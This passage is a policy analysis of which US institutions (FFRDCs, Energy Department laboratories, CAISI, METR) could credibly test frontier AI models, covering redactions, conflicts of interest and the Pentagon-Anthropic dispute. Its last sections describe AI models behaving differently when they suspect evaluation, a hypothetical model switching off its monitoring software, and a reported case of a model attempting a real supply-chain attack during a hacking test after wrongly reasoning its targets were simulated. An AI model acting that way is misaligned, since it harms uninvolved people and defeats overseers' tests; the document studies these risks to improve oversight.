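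Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the company down, and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

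METR kept the important right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under two, and it thought that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

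METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May, when it found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report drew on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence.

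### Where an FFRDC would have done better, and where METR did

An FFRDC could have given government officials the full evidence, because it is not allowed to keep secrets from its sponsor. Anthropic could have hidden details from the public but not easily from the Defense Department. In METR's case, Anthropic controlled what everyone else could read, and Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

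However, Anthropic might have shown an FFRDC much less. The assessment was voluntary and came a few months after the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company would have known that anything it revealed could reach the Pentagon. A center's duty to share everything with its sponsor helps when the law compels a developer to cooperate, but in a voluntary scheme it could easily lead the developer to refuse. An FFRDC also couldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping the check on computing power.

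The centers have a clearer advantage in classified testing. Their staff could run the NSA's benchmark, inspect the answers and explain a disputed score to officials, while METR would first need clearances and secure rooms. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to publicly available models, and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but an organization holding the secrets of several AI companies will attract more capable attackers.

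On the other hand, METR picked a question that no center had a public assignment to study. The order's benchmark covers hacking, not whether AI is speeding up AI research, and an FFRDC would have needed a sponsor to request and fund the work. METR could also tell the public that a powerful company's report was weak, whereas under Liu's plan a center's report would be classified and its sponsor would decide who saw it. METR also gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute.

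## The case for a new research center devoted to AI

All the plans described so far would borrow people from institutions with other jobs to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* instead proposes a new FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department. Despite its name, the National AI Laboratory would not be one of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Its main attraction is that AI would be its whole mission, so its staff could not be diverted to a weapons program that was behind schedule.

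### What the laboratory would do

Nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan involve Commerce, and the federation doubts that the department has enough experts to carry them out. The laboratory would:

- develop better ways to measure AI models, so that test scores predict how models perform in real use, and help turn these methods into international standards
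- look for security problems in American and foreign models, such as hidden backdoors, leaks of private data, and prompts that get a model to reveal information about biological weapons
- advise Commerce on which models and chips need export controls
- evaluate new models regularly and respond quickly to urgent security concerns

The center would also study how models work internally, help write guidelines for federal agencies that buy AI, and support exports of American AI. Testing frontier models would therefore be only part of its job and would compete with the other parts for staff. It would also be awkward for the center to look for faults in American AI while helping to sell it abroad.

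The federation hopes to attract researchers by letting them publish and pursue basic scientific questions. That could work, since some researchers already leave companies for universities that pay much less. But people who join for that freedom may not want to spend six weeks testing someone else's model.

CAISI would oversee the laboratory and continue to coordinate standards and technical policy within government, while the laboratory would do the large-scale technical work. The two would regularly exchange information and staff. The federation doesn't specify which of them would hold the agreements with developers. Leaving the agreements with CAISI would be simplest, because it already has several.

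### A pilot or a full center

The smaller version, a pilot called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It would be roughly the size of the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST, and its budget would be close to the running costs of Liu's plan. The pilot could not do everything on the list, but it would show whether the idea works.

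For the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person. That has to cover computers and offices as well as pay. An AI center with the same budget would employ far fewer than 700 people if it tried to pay close to industry salaries.

Computing would be expensive but manageable, because the laboratory would mostly experiment on models that companies had already trained. The federation expects computing for this work to cost millions of dollars a year, whereas training a single industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions.

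### Do existing centers fall short?

*35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC* requires a sponsor to ensure that existing sources "cannot effectively meet" its needs before it creates an FFRDC. The federation argues that none of the existing centers was set up for this work. The Software Engineering Institute serves the Defense Department, NIST's cybersecurity center concentrates on security, and Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up scientific discovery. Companies and universities do some of the work Commerce needs, but not all of it.

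This argument mostly concerns what the centers are assigned to do, which their sponsors can change. Los Alamos has already run an uplift study, and the Software Engineering Institute has written guidance with OpenAI on evaluating models. The federation itself later published Liu's plan, which assumes that four existing centers could take on one of the laboratory's tasks.

The legal test also covers more than FFRDCs. Scale AI built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, and METR tests models before release. NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation program in July 2026, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

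The federation's better argument rests on the range of tasks and the need for a tester without business ties. Gallo quotes a 2016 report by the Defense Business Board, a group of business advisers to the Pentagon. The report found that companies could provide most of the technical services that once only FFRDCs offered, but that there were still good reasons to use the centers, including avoiding conflicts of interest and access to companies' confidential information. Both reasons apply to export controls on AI, where Commerce might need to compare the secrets of several rival developers. They apply less to a chemistry test that a private firm has already built.

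Commerce could probably satisfy the requirement anyway, because the sponsor makes the finding itself. When NIST proposed its cybersecurity center, it wrote in *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2013) that no existing center or contract offered the services it required. It gave no details, though it asked the public about existing capabilities. Contractors might well object this time. Their trade association, the Professional Services Council, has argued that private firms can do much of the engineering work that FFRDCs do.

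NIST's own cybersecurity center is the strongest alternative to a new one. NIST renewed the contract through 2029, according to MITRE (2024). NIST announced that the original award allowed up to $5 billion of work over 25 years, but Federal Compass, a contract-data service, reported that only $204 million was committed over the first decade. Congress would still have to provide money for work under that ceiling, but Commerce could give the center more work without choosing a new contractor. Testing whether users can get around a model's safeguards seems to fit the center's present purpose. General evaluation of AI models would probably change that purpose, and the regulation sets the same conditions for changing a center's basic mission as for creating a new center.

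### The other legal steps

Commerce would have to meet nine more conditions:

| Condition | What it would mean for an AI center |
|---|---|
| Publish the required notices | Three over 90 days under the older text |
| Have enough government expertise to judge the center's work | CAISI would supply it |
| Notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | A formality |
| Control costs | Commerce would have to check that prices were reasonable |
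| Define the mission clearly enough to show which work belongs elsewhere | Commerce would have to separate it from the work of the cybersecurity center and private testers |
| Keep support reasonably steady | Congress would probably have to fund it every year |
| Make the center autonomous or a separate unit, free of conflicts of interest and open with its sponsor | An operator that also tests models for developers might have a conflict |
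| Avoid mass production unless a law allows it | Irrelevant |
| Get approval from the head of the agency | The Commerce Secretary would decide |

The condition on expertise is demanding. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million, would have to judge the quality of research at a laboratory with about 13 times that budget at full size. Strengthening CAISI would help, but it would also weaken the claim that no existing source can do the laboratory's work. Commerce would have to show that CAISI knows enough to supervise the laboratory but is too small or too constrained to replace it. Federal limits on hiring and pay make that position plausible.

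The interim purchasing rules keep these conditions but relax the notice requirement. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a sponsor needs to publish only one notice, at least 90 days before the contract action, and none if a law requires the center.

### When it could test its first model

The new notice rule would not save much time, because the notices take up little of it. NIST published its first notice on April 22, 2013, and its third on July 16, and expected to request proposals that summer. But it had not yet issued even a draft request when it held a meeting for interested companies on January 8, 2014, according to NIST's *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Proposed Federally Funded Research and Development*. It announced MITRE's contract on September 24, 2014, 17 months after the first notice. Preparing and running the competition took most of that time.

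The Federation of American Scientists says a new federally funded research center usually takes roughly 12 to 18 months to go from notice to full operation. The Department of Homeland Security gave notice of its systems engineering center in April 2008 and chose MITRE to run it in 2009.

A law authorizing a center doesn't necessarily speed up its creation, either. Congress authorized Homeland Security's first FFRDC in November 2002, and the department created it in April 2004, again about 17 months later. The department was brand new at the time, though, so Commerce might be faster.

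The center would then need staff, computers and access to models. NIST's cybersecurity center was to employ about 40 specialists, Technical.ly reported, and it joined an operation that had been running since 2012. The precedents don't show how long hiring would take at an AI center, so the third row of this table is an assumption:

| | Fast | Most likely | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
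| Contract | January 2028 (12 months) | June 2028 (17 months) | July 2028 (18 months) |
| Hiring and setup | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| First model tested | April 2028 | December 2028 | July 2029 |

The fast case requires an operator that can transfer a team from its other work. The slow case is more realistic for classified tests, because new employees would need security clearances. The pilot might be quicker to staff, but as an FFRDC it would still need the same approvals and a contract.

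So the best estimate is that a center announced in January 2027 would run its first test in December 2028, 23 months later. AI can change a great deal in that time. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, 13 months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

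The index measures paid work, so it can't be used to predict how dangerous the models of late 2028 will be. But a work plan written today would be based on models that will be badly out of date by the time the center opens. The delay matters less for the science of measurement, which will still need work in 2029. It is a serious problem if the center is meant to test the next few generations of models, and Commerce would have to pay for other testing in the meantime.

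### The ban on new Defense centers

The Defense Department has more experience sponsoring FFRDCs than Commerce, but it can't create this one. Every annual defense spending bill since 1993 has barred the department from establishing new centers. Gallo discusses the ban and the staff-year cap as responses to "mission creep", the tendency of centers to expand beyond their original purpose. Critics worry that this expansion takes work from private firms.

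The ban applies only to the Defense Department, so a civilian sponsor such as Commerce is not subject to it. Homeland Security and NIST both created centers while it was in force. The ban also helps explain why Liu's plan relies on existing Defense centers.

A separate law could matter if the Pentagon wanted to help pay for the laboratory. According to the summary in *FAR Overhaul*, the heads of the Defense Department, the military services, Homeland Security and NASA cannot spend defense money to operate an FFRDC created since June 1986 until they have sent Congress a report and waited 60 days. The law does not list Commerce, which would presumably use its own money anyway.

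### What Commerce and Congress did in 2026

There is no sign that Commerce has published a notice for the laboratory or that Congress has moved to require one. Commerce opened a National AI Center in San Francisco in March, but its purpose is to help American AI companies sell abroad, according to Smith (2026), in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*. In July, the department's chief technology officer suggested that the center could also help assess products for federal buyers. That would overlap slightly with the proposed laboratory's work, but it is very different from testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

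Congress has focused on CAISI. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which four senators from both parties introduced in February, would establish the center in law within NIST, with support from a consortium of companies, researchers and federal laboratories. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI certify private organizations to audit developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

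A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), has made more progress. The House science committee unanimously approved it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI, twice its current budget, and let it evaluate models under voluntary agreements, including in classified tests. It does not create an FFRDC, but it allows the Commerce Secretary to study whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the department.

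Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody yet knew the right amount. With $100 million, CAISI would have about three quarters of the budget suggested for the full laboratory, and it could start spending without waiting for a new contractor.

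But CAISI might have trouble spending the money well, because the bill lets it bypass the usual federal hiring and pay rules for at most 15 technical experts. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove that limit. Unless Congress raises the limit, the federation can still argue that an FFRDC could more easily build a large team.

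## Whether the laboratories and centers can judge models independently

Developers and the public need some reason to believe evaluators' findings, whoever employs the evaluators. Federal rules require every FFRDC to be objective, but bias could still come from ties to AI developers, from the other business of the organization that runs the center, or from heavy dependence on a sponsor that wants a particular answer.

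### Agreements with AI companies

The Energy Department is now a partner of most of the companies whose models it might test. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a department-led program that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, mainly by using AI. The following month, the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025).

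The NNSA sought long-term partners of its own. It asked developers, cloud companies and universities for ideas on building AI into its work, which includes "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" (NNSA, 2025). The request covered running AI on classified systems, preparing training data and improving models, but not evaluating frontier models.

The table shows what each side contributes to the main arrangements, and whether the public descriptions mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

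| Arrangement | Who provides what | Testing for danger |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department memorandums, December 2025 | Both sides agree to cooperate; OpenAI's memorandum leaves specific projects to later agreements | Not mentioned |
| Genesis commitments, July 2026 | Partners promise more than $800 million in computing, model access, expertise and direct funding | Not mentioned |
| Genesis commitments, October 2026 | Eleven companies promise $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits | Not mentioned |
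| NNSA red-teaming of Claude, from 2024 | The NNSA provides experts and Anthropic provides the model | Yes |
| Los Alamos biology study, 2024–25 | The laboratory pays for the study and OpenAI provides the models | Yes |

In July, the Department of Energy (2026) listed all 17 national laboratories as members of the Genesis consortium, along with 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. Wilkinson (2026) reported the October pledges in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's pledge is 20 times CAISI's annual budget.

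The government also gives money to companies. The department offered $293 million for Genesis research teams and required large teams to have a private partner. Wilkinson reported that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the participants in the first 278 awards.

The companies' pledges are less generous than they look, because product credits cost a company less than their face value and may win it long-term users. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company wanted more researchers to use frontier models alongside their existing tools (*Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*). The laboratories would also survive without the pledges, since businesses fund less than 1% of R&D at FFRDCs, although that figure may leave out free credits.

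The laboratories' dependence on companies for access to models is probably more serious than their financial dependence. A laboratory whose scientists have built their work around a company's model will want the next version too. The NNSA also relies on industry for some of its computers. It set up a cloud system for secret nuclear data with Amazon Web Services, another Genesis partner (NNSA, 2026).

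None of the Genesis announcements covers evaluating frontier models for dangerous abilities. The closest is a consortium working group on "AI model development and validation", mentioned in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). In a program about scientific discovery, validation probably means checking that a model gets the science right.

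OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) mentions the Los Alamos biology work as an existing project, not as part of the new memorandum. The company also described an event where more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on their own problems and gave feedback to guide future development. The laboratories therefore use OpenAI's models, help improve them and, at Los Alamos, have studied how dangerous they are.

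Giving the job to Commerce would not entirely avoid this problem. NIST joined the Genesis Mission in August, though it is carrying out two of its projects through centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure rather than CAISI (NIST, 2026).

### When a user can also be the judge

Using a model doesn't always disqualify a laboratory or center from evaluating it. The government buys cars and also crash-tests them, and scientists who use a model every day may notice abilities that a visiting evaluator would miss. A conflict of interest arises when a bad result would harm the evaluator's own institution.

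Suppose a weapons laboratory relies on a model for physics calculations, and its evaluators find that the public version gives useful advice on weapon design. They can report this without disrupting their colleagues' work, because the laboratory can keep its own copy on a classified system where every user has a clearance.

If evaluators find that a model their laboratory uses sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, the laboratory might have to stop using the model, and managers with a deadline would have a reason to question the result or ask for more tests. So a laboratory that uses a model is a more credible judge of the model's nuclear knowledge than of whether it can be trusted to work unsupervised. Fortunately, nuclear knowledge is also the subject on which the laboratories are hardest to replace.

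Comparing rival companies' models is harder to do credibly. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, so it would be a poor judge of whether a competitor's model is safer. The Energy Department has agreements with five major developers, which makes favoritism toward any one of them less likely. But the agreements also give the department a reason to avoid findings that would slow the whole industry.

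The Los Alamos biology study shows no sign of favoritism toward OpenAI. If anything, the laboratory's summary overstated the danger of the company's model. That is mildly reassuring, but it is only one small study, and OpenAI had little to lose because the model was already public.

### Dependence on the sponsor

Sponsors control a center's funding and renewal. At the Defense Department's centers, the primary sponsor must also approve all work before it goes into a contract, according to Gallo. A center therefore can't decide on its own to examine a model that its sponsor doesn't want examined.

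The Energy Department keeps a field office at each of its FFRDCs, where federal employees supervise daily operations. In 2013 three think tanks with different politics (the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) complained that these offices were regulating "research by proxy". Their concern was delay and cost, not slanted findings, but officials who work that closely with a laboratory would have plenty of chances to influence an evaluation.

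Renewal also gives a center a reason to please the offices that order its work. Defense sponsors judge their study and analysis centers largely by sending those offices a questionnaire, according to *Federal Research* (2019), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report. The Air Force asked them to rate each project's value from 1 to 10. When the Air Force reviewed RAND's center in 2015, it highlighted 28 of 207 projects to show how it had used the research. An official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples itself.

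A satisfaction survey is a bad way to judge an AI evaluator, because the office that ordered the test may be happiest with the result it hoped for. Such a survey is a reasonable way to learn whether a study of aircraft maintenance was useful.

Centers do tell their sponsors unwelcome things. In 2013 one of RAND's centers found that the Pentagon needed to rethink the assumptions behind its cost and schedule estimates for weapons programs. Officials told GAO that the study contributed to changes in policy and training. A sponsor usually wants honest advice on such questions, since bad advice wastes its money. Because replacing an operator is slow and expensive, one critical report is unlikely to end a decades-long relationship.

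The danger is greater when the sponsor has already taken a public position. If an Energy Department laboratory found a Genesis partner's model dangerous, the finding would embarrass the department as well as the company. The Defense Department has gone further and taken a position against one developer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept them, and it refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products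 within 180 days. This account comes from the court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

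On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence that they were hostile (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

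Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department could ask MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, one of its FFRDCs, to test an unreleased version of Claude for hacking ability. If asked now, the laboratory would first have to check whether the test was legal. The court described the risk as coming from the use of Claude in the department's systems "by the Department or its contractors", and MIT is a contractor. An isolated test computer might not count as one of those systems, but a cautious operator would want written permission.

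Anthropic would also have reasons to refuse. Any weakness it revealed to the laboratory could reach the Pentagon, which could use it to argue for another designation. In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. If the laboratory found Claude over the threshold, the resulting review could delay the model's release and help those suppliers.

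There is no evidence that Lincoln Laboratory would bend its results. Whether outsiders should believe them depends on what the laboratory was asked:

- "Can this model break into a well-defended network?" is a question the laboratory could answer credibly. It could show officials the network, the model's commands and the result, and another team could repeat the test. The Pentagon's legal case doesn't depend on the answer.
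- "Could Anthropic secretly change how this model behaves?" is much harder for a Defense center to answer credibly. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. If the laboratory found no such risk, it would undercut its sponsor in the middle of a lawsuit. If it agreed with the sponsor, skeptics would assume that it had been told what to find.

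If the laboratory found in Anthropic's favor on the second question, that would be more convincing than a finding against the company, because the laboratory would be disagreeing with the department that funds it.

For now, CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory would be a more credible tester of Claude. Anthropic has a testing agreement with CAISI, and in October it was among the companies that pledged resources to the Genesis Mission. Its relations with the Energy Department evidently survived the February order for all federal agencies to stop using its technology. But the president issued that order, and the Commerce and Energy departments also answer to him, so neither is completely detached from the dispute.

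### The other interests of MITRE and RAND

An FFRDC may not compete with private firms, but this ban doesn't extend to its parent organization. MITRE could therefore run a center that tests AI models while another part of the company helps build them.

MITRE wants to set up Federal Frontier Labs, partnerships with industry that would "develop next-generation AI architectures", prepare datasets and support commercial uses of AI. It has not named any partners in its description of the plan. If MITRE were developing models with one frontier developer, that developer's competitors would have good reason not to give MITRE's centers their unreleased models. A partnership on weather forecasting would hardly matter to an evaluator of frontier models.

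Critics have made a similar complaint about MITRE's older work. John Weiler, the head of the IT Acquisition Advisory Council, told Federal News Network that MITRE had several times done research for the government and then bid on the work to implement it. His claim is an accusation, not an official finding. David Berteau, who also complained of blurred lines in the story, led a trade association whose members compete with FFRDCs for work. The equivalent in AI testing would be an organization that finds flaws in a model and then offers to fix them for a fee.

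The Defense Department has some power to prevent such conflicts. GAO explained that the department's rules call for sponsoring agreements that bar an FFRDC from commercial work and limit its parent as needed to protect the center's integrity. So the department could make MITRE choose between developing models with a company and testing them for the government.

The concern about RAND is its donors. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Critics argued that a wealthy donor's fears of AI catastrophe were shaping federal policy through a supposedly neutral institution. RAND replied that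 its purpose is to research important subjects and share its expertise with policymakers.

That is a fair defense of advising the White House, but it doesn't address the worry about money. A donor can influence an institution by funding some questions and not others, even if the donor never changes a result. In this case, a donor who fears AI might welcome alarming results, while an investor in Anthropic might prefer reassuring ones about Claude.

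Donor influence doesn't easily explain RAND's published findings. RAND published a reassuring red-team study of biological attacks in January 2024, soon after the grants, and an alarming one a year later. Donors don't pay for the work that RAND's FFRDCs do for their sponsors, so the objection about donor influence applies mostly to RAND's other AI research.

### Policies on paper

The main official evidence on conflicts of interest is fairly reassuring. In 2019, GAO found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers, three of them RAND's, had conflict-of-interest policies and practices in line with the rules. Staff have to protect confidential information and report financial interests. When people start a project, the Institute for Defense Analyses checks whether they have ties to relevant companies, and it may grant a waiver for stakes in a company worth less than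 $15,000. A RAND employee who inherited stock during a project sold it.

But GAO reached this finding by reading the policies and interviewing officials and center staff. That method can show that a center has sensible rules, but not whether staff always follow them or whether a tie to a company ever changed a result. An auditor would have to examine disclosure forms and repeat some of the work to find out.

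GAO's examples of conflicts were also all personal, such as an employee whose spouse worked for the Navy. These are relatively easy to fix, because the employee can sell stock or move to another project. Reassigning an employee wouldn't resolve a conflict with MITRE's own business. None of the five study centers is among the four that Liu proposed for AI testing.

Three months later, GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020) examined a pilot program that gave Defense centers easier access to contractors' confidential data, similar to the data an AI evaluator would handle. Six of the department's ten centers took part, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and the Software Engineering Institute, both on Liu's list. The centers had agreed to certify financial disclosure forms every year, but GAO found that some weren't doing so and that the Pentagon had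 no process for checking.

GAO recommended that the department make sure the centers followed the protections. Officials agreed with the recommendation but never produced evidence that they had acted on it, and GAO closed it as not implemented. The department asked sponsors and centers about violations, and they reported none. That is somewhat reassuring, but a center that skips its disclosure forms may not notice a violation.

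The Pentagon office that oversees all ten centers also has limited information about them. GAO reported in 2022 that, between the reviews held every five years, the office relied on sponsors' willingness to share performance data and had met resistance when it asked for spending figures on individual projects.

The evidence on the Energy Department's laboratories is older. In 2008, GAO reviewed eight FFRDCs, including some of the department's centers, and that review also relied on documents and interviews. It took place long before the laboratories partnered with AI companies.

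### What would make the findings more credible

The usual proposals are a separate evaluation unit, published methods and disclosure of ties. All of them would help, but they address different problems.

A separate unit would mainly protect evaluators from the laboratory's partnerships with developers. Its head would have no responsibility for Genesis projects, and it would have its own budget, so that a company couldn't punish it by withdrawing credits from other scientists. The separation would be weaker than the one Congress made for nuclear power in 1974, because the unit would still share a laboratory director and a sponsor with the people who use the models.

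Before a test, a center could publish how it will prompt the model, how it will grade the answers and what score counts as dangerous. This would limit a sponsor's ability to change the rules after learning which company had done badly. If the method is classified, the center could leave a copy with cleared staff at another agency. It could also remove the developer's name from the answers before experts grade them. This would give graders less room to favor a partner or punish an opponent, although some would still recognize a model's style.

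Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to adopt. Each report could list the credits, joint projects and donations that connect the center or its parent to the developer, along with any dispute between the developer and the sponsor. Readers could decide how much to discount the findings. But disclosure doesn't remove bias, and few people can read a classified report.

None of this would show whether the results are right. To check them, a second center with a different sponsor would have to repeat some of the evaluations. Suppose a center completes 30 evaluations a year, Liu's upper estimate, and pressure from its sponsor has distorted three of them. If the second center repeated five chosen at random, it would have a 43% chance of including at least one distorted evaluation. If it repeated ten, the chance would be 72%.

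Even then, a disagreement might only mean that one team was better at prompting, so the two centers would need to compare their logs. Developers would also have to trust another organization with their models. Each evaluation takes about one staff-year, so repeating ten would take about ten. While the lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic continues, it would make sense to repeat every test of Claude that a Defense center carries out.

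## Which AI risks fit the laboratories' missions

Even an impartial evaluator needs to know the subject, and no institution knows every subject that worries officials. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for AI regulation in which NIST would write safety standards, and the government and outside groups would both test models continuously. The framework has no legislative text, but an unnamed committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested how to divide the testing. Testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon "might be something where you need national security expertise", the aide said. A third-party tester might know more about AI agents that deceive their operators or escape their testing environments.

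That is a sensible starting point. The table extends it to the other main risks.

| Risk | Who knows the subject best | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The NNSA and its three laboratories | A public order to test models, and any publicly known test before release |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Federal biodefense scientists, some Energy laboratories, universities and private firms | A public order putting one agency in charge |
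| Hacking | The NSA and several Defense centers | An outside check on the NSA |
| Attacks on the power grid | Livermore and Idaho National Laboratory | Published results for named frontier models |
| Deception and loss of control | Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute | Access to classified US systems |
| Automated AI research | The developers themselves, and METR | A legal right for outsiders to see company data |

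### Weapons

Help with building nuclear weapons is the AI risk that best fits the laboratories' missions. The NNSA already works to stop other countries and terrorists from getting these weapons, so checking whether a model gives useful advice on weapon design is a natural extension of its job. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists AI models that the department uses for nonproliferation and calls them "critical for assessing nuclear-related risks of external proprietary models" (models owned by outside companies). One plausible use is to have a model trained on classified data grade thousands of an external model's answers, leaving cleared physicists to check a sample.

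The aide put biological weapons in the same category, but knowledge of biology is much less concentrated. Most of it is published, and Active Site and Scale AI have run large biology and chemistry tests without a weapons laboratory. Cleared specialists matter mainly for narrower questions whose answers governments keep secret, such as how past weapons programs solved particular problems.

Even for those questions, an Energy Department laboratory isn't the obvious choice. Homeland Security sponsors an FFRDC for biological threats, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland. Its scientists would probably judge a classified biology test better than most people at Los Alamos. But the center isn't known for testing language models, while Los Alamos has at least run a study with a model and novices.

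### Hacking and the power grid

The aide didn't mention hacking, where the NSA and the Defense Department's centers have the most relevant experience. The Energy Department has an advantage only with the machines that run power plants and the grid. A good general hacker may not know which of a substation's controls would cause a blackout and which would only set off an alarm. Livermore's testbeds use that knowledge, and the department has its own reasons to maintain them. It wants AI to help solve 26 problems, including "Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy," according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), and grid operators will need to know which models they can trust.

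A model can also misbehave during a hacking test. In July 2026, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people will install.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. A Defense center that tests hacking could face the same problem. Isolated computers would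 protect outsiders, but the center's staff would still need to recognize the behavior when it occurred.

### Why testing for deception takes different skills

A physicist can check whether a model's answer to a question about weapon design is right. The evaluators' job is to get the best performance they can from the model.

Testing for deception is almost the reverse, because the evaluators want to know what the model does when nobody is steering it, and too much help would spoil the test. They have to build a situation that gives the model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. They then read its actions and reasoning to work out whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake, and change one detail of the situation at a time to see what caused the statement. A nuclear clearance doesn't help with this work, which takes software engineers who can build a convincing fake company or computer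 network and researchers who have read many model transcripts.

The hardest part of evaluating a model's behavior is keeping the model from noticing the evaluation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behavior. A model may behave well because it suspects a test.

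If a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 test runs, its true rate of misconduct, taking the results at face value, is probably below 0.3%, by the same method that applied to Anthropic's nuclear classifier. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only 40 show how it acts when it doesn't suspect one, and its rate of misconduct then could be as high as 7%. The limit could be higher still, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

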